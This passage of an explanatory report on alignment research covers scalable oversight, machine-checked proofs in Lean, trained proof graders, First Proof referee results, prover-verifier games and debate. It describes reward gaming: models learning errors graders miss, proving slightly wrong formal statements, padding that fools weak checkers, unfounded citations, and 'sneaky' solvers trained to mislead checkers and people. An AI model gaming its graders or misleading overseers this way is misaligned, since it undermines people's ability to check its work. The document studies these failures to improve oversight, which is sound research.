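Carlsmith discusses a more direct version, in which developers train an AI to imitate a trusted alignment researcher. If the AI behaved like that person even on questions nobody could check, people could trust its answers about as much as they trust the researcher's. He considers it an open question whether this would work, and any one researcher may have written too little to train the AI on.

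### Better oversight

The other approach is to help people give better feedback. Simple measures include choosing and training reviewers carefully, having them deliberate in a structured way, and making agents point out the most important decisions in their work. Bowkis and colleagues think these would help but not be enough for the hardest tasks. More ambitious methods, known as *scalable oversight*, use AI to break a judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue until they narrow the dispute to one point that a person can check.

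But some of the smaller questions may be hard too. A reviewer of a safety assessment might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new agent. Experts could disagree about that, whereas existing methods generally assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer. Breaking up the task helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Carlsmith similarly argues that a large team of untrained workers probably could not evaluate a new paper on string theory, even if they divided it into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it.

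The answers also have to be combined. Most existing methods work as if this were straightforward, as it is in a logical proof, where the conclusion follows if every step is correct. But in a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that may depend on one another. In the ten-paper example, a team could judge each paper perfectly and still report a risk of 0.1% instead of 17%. Bowkis and colleagues do not know of an oversight method that handles this satisfactorily.

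Carlsmith's version of the goal makes oversight somewhat easier, because people would only have to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which they already do for one another. But they usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do sound research, and they may lack that reason with an AI.

### Testing agents on finished research

To test any method, researchers need hard judgements whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that ended after an agent's *knowledge cutoff*, the date of the latest material it learned from. The experimenters would give the agent the project's code, meeting notes and intermediate documents up to some point, let it continue, and compare it with human researchers. Because the project is finished, the experimenters would know what the original team eventually found.

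Experimenters could use the same material to test the remedies. They could train agents on various checkable tasks and see which training most improves the agents' judgement on finished projects. Older models would be useful for this, because their earlier cutoffs leave more projects to choose from. Experimenters could also have non-experts try to solve the projects with AI help, dividing and reviewing the work in different ways, to see which arrangements lead to correct results.

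Researchers can also get known answers from tasks that are easy for experts to judge but not for other people. They could give non-experts a new oversight method and measure how much closer it brings their judgments to the experts'. To test whether agents can combine related evidence, researchers could ask them to predict sets of events that depend on one another.

A third proposal is an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which errors each kind of review misses. However, planted errors may differ from the ones agents make when they are trying to do good work, so a review process that catches most planted errors could still miss unintentional ones.

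Bowkis and colleagues also suggest reducing how much evidence people must judge. An agent would replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture their findings. To score the new studies, another agent would read only those studies and try to predict the original conclusions. People could check the few studies more carefully and would have fewer dependencies to track. But the score measures how faithfully the new studies preserve the original conclusions, so if all the original papers relied on the same false assumption, the highest-scoring studies would preserve that mistake too.

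Tests on finished research have a similar weakness. The answer key is the original researchers' conclusions, which may be wrong, especially if the project ended only a few months earlier. Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing projects whose results other teams have confirmed, but those tend to be the easiest to check. An agent could do well on them and still be unreliable when judging a system more capable than any people have studied.

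## Mathematical proofs and machine checking

Mathematics provides a more reliable standard for judging answers than finished research projects do, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. But most AI systems learned to write proofs the way people do, in ordinary language mixed with formulas, and someone had to read those proofs closely to find out whether they were right.

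By early 2025, Demski needed longer with each new model to find the flaw in its proofs. He mentions in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that a colleague expected him to need a team of mathematicians for the next model's proofs. Demski disagreed, because he could ask the model for a version that a computer could check and count the proof as a failure if the model could not produce one.

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five small unsolved problems from their own field, a branch of optimisation. They meant the problems to take a good student no more than a day. They attached one or two relevant papers to each problem but withheld their conjectures. GPT-5's proofs for three of the problems were nearly correct, and one of these refuted their conjecture. The proofs for the other two looked convincing, but a detailed reading exposed deep flaws.

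GPT-5's proof for the first problem was nearly correct, but it relied on an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, which GPT-5 neither stated nor checked. The result was still right. Finding such gaps took so much work that Feldman and Karbasi tested only one model.

### Three ways to reward a proof

A skipped condition can also ruin a proof. Take the claim that if a² is divisible by 12, for a whole number a, then a is divisible by 12 too:

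1. If a prime number divides a², it also divides a. (This is a standard theorem.)
2. Since 12 = 3 × 4, both 3 and 4 divide a².
3. By step 1, 3 divides a.
4. By step 1, 4 divides a.
5. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, their product, 12, divides a.

The claim is false, because 6² = 36 is divisible by 12 but 6 is not. The mistake is in step 4, which applies a theorem about primes to 4. A hurried reader could easily miss it, since step 4 looks just like step 3 and all the other steps are valid.

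The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer matches an answer key. Suppose a model is asked for the smallest positive whole number whose square is divisible by 15. If it wrongly assumes that any divisor of a² also divides a, it will answer 15, which is correct, and receive the full reward. Training then strengthens this false rule, which would give 12 instead of 6 if the question used 12 in place of 15. This reward also can't be used for the many problems that ask for a proof and have no final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and often judge other invalid proofs to be correct.

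A second option is to have a language model read the proof and grade it. A good grader would catch the error in step 4. But as with language models that check answers against rubrics, a model trained on its grades may learn to make the errors it misses.

The third option is a *proof assistant*, such as Lean. The theorem and its proof must be written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from theorems already proved. In Lean, anyone who uses the theorem in step 1 must supply a proof that the number is prime. This is easy for 3 but impossible for 4, so Lean would stop at step 4, however confident the wording. It would also have stopped at GPT-5's inequality until someone proved the missing condition.

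Lean lets a writer leave a step unproved or add a new axiom, so a careless or dishonest writer could assume the conclusion. But Lean tracks the axioms behind every theorem. A tool called Comparator checks that a proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. After this check, only the statement itself could still be wrong.

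### Training a grader of written proofs

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025, formal proofs still took a lot of computing power to find. The company tried instead to train a model to check proofs written in ordinary language.

The developers collected 17,503 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The developers then trained a grader to list a proof's faults and score it. The grader's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

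A grader could earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, also on experts' ratings, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so that inventing faults would lower the reward. The average rating of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Those ratings came from the same second grader used in training, so part of the rise could come from the first grader learning to write reports that this grader rates highly, whether or not the faults are real.

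Next, the developers trained a model to write proofs for the first grader. When they asked it to assess its own work, it tended to declare a proof correct even if the grader easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that the model had to follow each proof with a self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × grader's score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

The accuracy term is 1 minus the gap between the model's score for itself and the grader's score, with the result multiplied by the second grader's rating of the self-assessment. If that rating is perfect, the rewards are as follows.

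| Grader's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model with a flawed proof earned more reward by admitting the flaw, and more still by fixing it first. The instructions also told the model that the worst response was a wrong solution presented as correct. The Old Bailey prosecutors were instructed to be honest too, but their reward favoured making things up.

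The second row shows that the model loses 0.24 in reward if it reports a fatal flaw that the grader has missed. This is a weakness, because the model is rewarded for predicting the grader, which amounts to honesty only when the grader is right.

The grader therefore had to improve along with the model. In the last two rounds of training, the developers stopped using human labels. The grader examined each new proof several times, and the second grader checked any faults it reported. A proof got a 1 if the second grader confirmed none of the reported faults. If it confirmed enough of them, the proof got the lowest score the grader had given it. The developers could send unclear cases to experts, and otherwise discarded them. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But a proof whose flaws both graders consistently missed would enter the training data labelled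 as correct.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Repeated grading reduces the effect of random errors. If each check independently has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But repetition doesn't correct bias, so if the grader never detects a certain kind of flaw, all 64 checks will miss it.

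Human experts graded the final proofs, so these results do not depend on the model's assessment of its own work. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the actual errors in its proof. But competition problems have known solutions of a manageable length, and the experts saw only the highest-scoring proofs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many wrong proofs the grader would accept on harder material.

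*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an Nvidia model, Nemotron, that still uses this method. It accepts a proof only after checking it about 64 times and approving it every time, though the developers had three models from other companies grade the results of their comparisons. Olympiad problems are no longer much of a test for the best systems. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed the 2026 olympiad under a standard that gave no points if any essential step was unproven.

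Panels of graders can also fail for technical reasons. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declared a problem solved and three models reviewed the proof. Two found it wrong. The third never read it because of a technical error, but the software recorded the error as a rejection, so the verdict appeared unanimous.

### Research problems and human referees

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. The public had a week to try ten problems. AI systems solved at least six of them, but some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

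For the second round, in June, the organisers ran four systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Each solution carried an animal's name instead of its author's, and two or three referees graded it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Referees treated an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without their checking the repair.

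Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and one solution impressed the referees by taking a different approach from the human proof. But the referees repeatedly found that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a reference to a paper that did not contain the result.

One problem concerned a weighted sum of random events that each happen with probability p, and asked for which p the sum reaches its average with probability at least p. Two systems based their proofs on the same kind of lemma and credited it to the literature, where the referees could not find it. The referees constructed a counterexample to one system's version. Slightly weakening the other system's version gives a conjecture that nobody has proved. The rest of the second system's proof was straightforward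 and appeared to be correct, so nearly all of the problem's difficulty was in the lemma it credited to the literature.

A grader with less knowledge of the literature than these referees might have accepted the citation. To prevent this, DeepSeek's grading rules give no credit for a cited result unless the solution also proves it. That works for competitions, but it would be almost impossible to write research papers that way. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the First Proof referees' verdicts as an answer key for AI graders and blocks those graders from websites where they could find the verdicts.

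In the third round, in October, the organisers also tried to discourage convincing but wrong proofs. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system that declined to answer received 0. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, answering raises the score on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring takes into account the effort wasted on reading a wrong proof.

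| System | Main model | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined five problems. Siege got three of the other five right, while every solution from Humanize had major errors. Each problem was solved by at least one system, but First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and that a third of ProofCouncil's answers scored below zero for exposition. A correct proof that is hard to follow still takes up an expert's time. Some researchers have tried to train for readability directly, so far mainly on grade-school maths with a small model as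 the checker.

The problems and scoring changed between rounds, so the rise from seven problems to ten is only a rough sign of progress. Grading did not get easier. The third round again needed about 30 experts, this time to grade five systems on ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages.

### Results with a machine-checked proof

AI systems now produce mathematics much faster than referees can read it. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, each with a Lean proof. The manuscripts came to 249 pages, but *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the company noze, observes that a reader who trusts Lean has to check only twelve formal statements.

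On 6 October, OpenAI followed this with 372 results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% had a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers and repaired 14 others, which is normal for new mathematics. According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers that month after someone found a sign error, and none of them had a formal proof. Checking a proof in Lean catches sign errors that a tired referee can miss.

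The most striking result came on 24 November, when OpenAI's model proved that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, so its exponent is 3. Mathematicians had spent decades lowering the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2.

Half of this was already known. In October, OpenAI had published a method that reaches 9/4, and several mathematicians soon proved the same bound in their own ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the argument for other specialists. The new part was the proof that no faster method exists. If one did, applying it repeatedly would shrink a network that tests whether the items in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than another part of the work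 shows is possible.

The paper is 111 pages long and depends on other new papers, so a referee might need months. The formal statement is short. It says that the best achievable exponent is 9/4 for programs that compute the matrix product exactly by adding, subtracting and multiplying, with each operation counted as one unit. The website Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran it through two separate checkers.

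Comparing the Lean statement with the paper is still worthwhile because they differ. The paper's main theorem also allows programs to divide and gives a minimum number of operations for every size of matrix, neither of which the Lean proof covers. Division makes little difference here, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite number systems, such as the real numbers, can avoid it without increasing the exponent. Lean did not flag this difference, which Maier found by reading both versions.

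### Proving the wrong thing

A larger mismatch can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose someone asks whether two positive cubes can add up to another cube, and the formal version leaves out the word "positive". Lean will then accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a solution, even though the answer to the original question is no. When a model writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded only when Lean accepts the proof, writing a slightly wrong statement may be the easiest way to earn the reward.

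The website Left to Solve invites people to use their AI agents on 45,232 open problems, and by December 2026 news reports credited it with 2,616 solutions. *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Number 10, reports that thousands of the machine-accepted entries still needed review and that reviewers had already classed many as answers to the wrong question.

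One precaution is to finalize the statements before anyone tries to prove them. *OEIS Open* (2026) used 492 conjectures about number sequences that other researchers had already translated with an AI system and published. The newest models settled 43% to 44% of a random sample. The AI translation may have introduced errors, but the models doing the proofs could not change the statements to make them easier to prove.

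Only the definitions that the final statement uses need this kind of scrutiny. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in Lean with Claude's help. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that critics found intermediate definitions in it with no real content. Such definitions make a proof harder to understand, but they cannot make a false theorem pass unless the final statement relies on them.

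A formal proof also does not show that a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed the mistake, because the theorems were true.

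The opposite mistake occurred with the matrix paper. The bound on networks that test whether items are all different settled a question from the 1970s about the size of logic circuits. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed this until two outside mathematicians read the proof.

### Where there is nothing to formalise

These successes concern questions that someone has already stated precisely. *First Proof* (2026), by the organisers of the first round, describes answering such questions as the last and best-specified stage of mathematical research. Mathematicians must first choose a good question, or the definitions that make it approachable, and the organisers knew of no good way to test AI systems on that earlier work.

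In experimental science, a proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from assumptions about the world, but not that the assumptions are true. Lean could verify every line of the calculation about ten favourable papers on a new agent's safety, including the final 17%, but it could not determine whether the chance of a false shared assumption is 20% or 1%.

A further difficulty for alignment research is that nobody knows how to state the theorem to be proved. A proof might establish that a network's output stays within certain limits for certain inputs, but "this model is not scheming" has no accepted formal version. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* argues more generally that researchers lack a good formal account of what it would mean to solve the hardest parts of AI safety.

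## Training a solver against a weaker checker

When nobody can state a claim formally, a reader has to judge an argument in ordinary language, and some arguments are easier to judge than others. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large OpenAI model to write solutions that a much smaller model could judge. They hoped this would also improve *legibility* for people, meaning how reliably a reader can tell from a solution whether it is right.

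They used school mathematics problems with known numerical answers.

### Correct but unreadable

The experimenters first trained the large model only to get the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not encourage readable solutions.

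OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured the effect on readers by collecting 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from more heavily trained models as on those from less heavily trained ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader's check is most useful.

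Here the reward was exact and the model became more accurate, unlike in the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues. But people still became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a *prover-verifier game*, in which a large model (the prover, or solver) writes solutions and a small model (the verifier, or checker) scores them. In its helpful role, the solver earns reward for convincing solutions that are right, and in its sneaky role, for convincing solutions that are wrong. The checker learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

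The training aims to satisfy two conditions. *Completeness* means that the helpful solver's solution to every problem is correct and the checker accepts it. *Soundness* means that the checker rejects every wrong solution that any solver of the same kind could write. Soundness alone is not enough, because a checker could achieve it by rejecting every solution, including the correct ones.

Neural networks cannot meet these conditions perfectly, so the experimenters looked for approximate versions. They wanted a helpful solver that is usually correct, a checker that accepts most of the solver's correct solutions, and a low false positive rate under a limited set of attacks.

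In the mathematical version of the game, the checker gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1. Its error is smallest when it gives 1 to a right solution and 0 to a wrong one:

checker's utility = −½ × average error on helpful solutions − ½ × average error on sneaky solutions

The solver's reward for each solution is r(v, q). Here q is 1 if the solution fits the solver's role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it does not:

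solver's reward = ½ × average r(v, q) in the helpful role + ½ × average r(v, q) in the sneaky role

The function r must satisfy two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Under the first condition, a solution that fits the role always receives a higher reward than one that does not, however convincing either is. Under the second, a more convincing solution receives a higher reward than a less convincing one if both fit the role.

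Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealised case of this game, the desired properties of completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are at a *Stackelberg equilibrium* led by the checker. In this equilibrium, the checker first commits to a way of scoring, taking into account that the solver will respond with whatever earns the most. Neither player can then gain by changing its strategy.

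The main idea of the proof is that if the checker gave a wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky solver could earn more by submitting it, and the checker would lose utility. Similarly, if the helpful solver got a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a right solution.

The theorem assumes that the solver can give any solution to any problem, that it always gives the same solution to the same problem, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. The proof also assumes that the checker can reach zero error, without showing that a small model can do so. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) studied the simpler game that inspired this one. In that game, the solver sends one message and the checker accepts or rejects it. They showed that when the game's assumptions are relaxed, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to be a valid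 proof system, or vice versa.

### One round of training

In practice, the experimenters trained the two models in turn over several rounds, using separate halves of the problem set. Each round has four steps:

1. A fresh copy of the small model trains as the checker. It compares right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right ones higher. In the first round, all the solutions come from the untrained solver.
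2. A fresh copy of the large model receives problems along with an instruction to be helpful or sneaky. The sneaky instruction asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
3. The solver writes a batch of solutions to each problem, the checker scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the solver.
4. The round ends when the sneaky solver's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful solver's right ones. Solutions from both roles then join the next checker's training data.

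A trick that fools one checker is therefore less likely to fool the next, and the sneaky solver has to find another.

The reward that worked best compares the checker's score for each solution with the batch average. A solution that scores above average receives the difference if it fits the role and the negative of that difference if it does not. Solutions at or below the average receive −1. A second reward gives a solution the checker's score if it fits the role and −2 if it does not.

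Suppose Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The table shows what four solutions would earn if they formed one batch. The scores are invented, but the two wrong solutions contain errors that OpenAI's sneaky solver made on this problem when it answered 36 in the first round and 75 in the third.

| Solution | Checker's score | Difference from average | First reward (helpful, sneaky) | Second reward (helpful, sneaky) |
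|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and reaches 45 | 2.0 | +1.1 | +1.1, −1.1 | 2.0, −2.0 |
| Clear, but multiplies 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age and reaches 75 | 1.4 | +0.5 | −0.5, +0.5 | −2.0, 1.4 |
| Muddled, but reaches 45 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.0, −1.0 | 0.4, −2.0 |
| States that 5 × 9 = 36 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.0, −1.0 | −2.0, −0.2 |

Under the first reward, a helpful solver gets a lower reward for the muddled right solution (−1.0) than for the convincing wrong one (−0.5). This breaks the theorem's first condition on rewards. Kirchner and colleagues did this deliberately so that the solver would learn to be convincing before it learned to fit its role.

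The second reward satisfies both conditions on this scale but worked less well. The experimenters think the helpful and sneaky solvers quickly adopted different styles, so the checker could score solutions by style instead of correctness. In support of this, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training with the second reward, but with the first it did little better than guessing by the last round.

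The experimenters also tried removing the roles and rewarding the solver for the checker's score alone, as in RLHF, while retraining the checker between rounds. The checker generally became harder to fool, but in a small pilot study, people's accuracy did not change significantly.

### Accuracy and legibility

The paper gives most of its results as charts. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the model trained with the game and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that training with the game improved accuracy half as much as training only for correctness, which implies that the untrained model solved about 40% of the problems.

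| Training | Accuracy | How well people judged the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond examples of written mathematics | about 40% (implied) | Well |
| Correctness only | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Prover-verifier game | 60% | About as well as with no further training |

People judged the helpful solver's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each model, so they could not have improved simply because the solver was right more often. By the end, however, they had only returned to the level they reached with the untrained model, so the game kept solutions as legible as they were at the start while the solver's accuracy rose.

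People became less accurate at judging the sneaky solver's solutions from round to round, though they still labelled a fairly high share correctly. Their accuracy may have fallen because the errors were increasingly confined to one place. In GPT-4's ratings of short passages, the average passage became more sound while the worst remained very poor.

The human result for sneaky solutions is weak evidence because it comes from the pilot study, in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, with a minute per solution. Their accuracy in later rounds may have fallen partly because they were tired, and practice may have hidden some of the decline.

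If the decline is real, the game also produces a model that is good at misleading people. The helpful and sneaky solvers are the same model given different instructions, so a developer who releases the helpful solver also releases the sneaky one unless further training removes the sneaky behavior. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful models to persuade, even if the audience is other AI systems, could lead to the manipulation of people.

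### How weak the checker can be

To test the checkers, the experimenters trained new solvers solely to fool them, using three different rewards. These solvers generally needed more training to fool checkers from later rounds. After the first round, none managed within 8,000 steps to fool a checker with a hundredth of the solver's training compute. For several rounds, solvers trained with two of the three rewards could still fool a checker with a thousandth of the compute.

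Training went similarly when the checker had anywhere from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the solver's compute. When the checker had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak solvers that wrote illegible solutions. One solver, asked for the age of Shawna's father, wrote at length about "useful notations" and "naming conventions", switched to adding up sums of money, and answered 385. The checker was probably too weak to distinguish such padding from mathematics.

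A checker as large as the solver also worked badly. It did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solver became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself. They did not tune the settings for each size, so a wider range of checker sizes might work with better settings.

The plan is to use the method on systems far more capable than people. But improving the writing helps only if the reader can follow a well-written solution, and some of these systems' solutions may be too difficult for any human reader.

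### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suggest that it arises partly because the solver uses its working to find the answer, while the reader uses the same working to check it. A method that helps the solver, such as trying several approaches at once, may confuse the reader.

They proposed letting one model reach its answer by any method and training a second to turn the result into a clear justification. This might also be safer, since rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could teach it to hide its intentions.

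Kim and Lee tested a version of this proposal. They trained a solver only for correctness, then kept it fixed. A second model, the *translator*, learned to rewrite the solver's work for a small checker. In its sneaky role, the translator was given the right answer and wrote a convincing case for a different one.

They also changed the definition of completeness. The checker must accept every correct solution from the translator, but the translator does not have to be correct on every problem, because accuracy is the solver's job. They proved that at an equilibrium of this game, completeness and soundness hold and the translator is *faithful*, which means only that its final answer matches the solver's.

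The translator's instructions include the solver's answer, and any rewrite with a different answer receives a reward of −2. The instructions also ask the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward does not depend on whether it does.

A faithful translator must repeat the solver's answer even when it is wrong, but ideally its rewrite would make the error easy to see. Kim and Lee tried to encourage this by giving a rewrite of a wrong solution a negative reward if the checker scored it as more convincing than average. However, a less convincing rewrite receives a reward of −2, while the penalty for a convincing one can never exceed about 1.7, because the translator writes only four versions at a time and their scores are standardised. A convincing rewrite of a wrong solution therefore still gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one.

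The experiment used small, older models, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the checker. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with a version of the original game | 22.3% |

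The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it had to keep nearly all of the solver's accuracy. The comparison with the original game probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee note that the model in the last row had to write its checkable solution without first reasoning about the problem, which may have lowered its accuracy.

It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but one of their examples leaves out a step. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver correctly added 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator calculated the 126 but then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

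The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. This wrong answer follows more naturally from its working than the other version's answer does from its own. The other version still gets full marks for faithfulness because its final answer matches the solver's.

### The need for known answers

Both methods need an answer key during training. Without one, the experimenters could not label examples for the checker or tell whether a solution fits the solver's role. The trained checker and solver can work on new problems, but developers cannot use this training directly on questions nobody can answer, including many in alignment research.

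Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write checkable solutions in many subjects with known answers might also write them in subjects without known answers. They could not test this because they trained on only one set of problems.

Labels based only on final answers could also teach the checker to accept invalid steps that happen to lead to right answers. *SPC* (2025) describes a game that labels single steps instead. A sneaky model changes one step of a correct solution, and a critic tries to spot the error. Another model tests whether the new step is wrong by finishing the solution many times from each version of the step. The pair enters the game only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and none from the changed step do.

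*Beyond Correctness* (2026) drops the sneaky role and gives a model extra reward if a second model can reach the right answer from part of the first model's reasoning, cut off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), the solver receives honest or misleading criticism and has to decide whether to change its solution. These methods still depend on known answers.

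### Code, logic and science

Hammond and Adam-Day applied the idea to computer programs. They took correct programs from APPS, the set of programming problems that Wen and colleagues also used, and had a model insert subtle bugs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the solver and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the checker, which had to decide whether each program was correct.

The largest gains came from letting the checker question the solver over several messages. Accuracy was around 11% higher than with a checker trained alone. However, the lone checker also became much more accurate when training sometimes replaced its guesses with the correct labels, so some of the original gain may have come from comparing against a poorly trained baseline.

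There is a theoretical reason to expect questions to help. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives an example in which a solver claims that two networks of labelled points have different structures. The checker secretly chooses one network, shuffles its labels and asks the solver which one it was. If the structures differ, a capable solver can always tell. If they are the same, the solver can only guess, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about 0.1%. The checker can therefore test the claim without being able to compare the networks itself.

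Few practical tasks have a test this clear-cut, so it also matters how legible models' reasoning is without special training. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles from law school admission tests and graduate-level science questions. They gave small models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models solved the problem.

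More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked 11th of 12 in helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, so the trade-off is not inevitable, though its reasoning was much longer. Three reward models showed almost no preference for helpful reasoning among correct solutions, so training a model against them would do little to make its reasoning more helpful.

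Roytburg and colleagues then had small models judge whether the reasoning was right, and the results depended on the subject. In mathematics, the small models caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms when the reasoning came from a model that ranked highly for helpfulness. In logic, they raised fewer false alarms on planted errors but did not catch more of them. In science, the link between helpfulness ranking and the small models' performance disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the small models' lack of knowledge. A small model can redo a calculation from the text, but it cannot use the text to check whether a stated fact about chemistry is true.

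## Debate between two models

A checker that cannot tell whether a claim about chemistry is true might get help from a second strong model rewarded for pointing out mistakes. *Debate* is a training method based on this idea. Two models argue in front of a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The method trains both models to persuade and relies on their opposition to make true answers win.

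### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two models, Alice and Bob. Both answer the same question, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. A single model can improve by playing both sides, as Go programs have done. After training, people can use the model's answer without running a debate.

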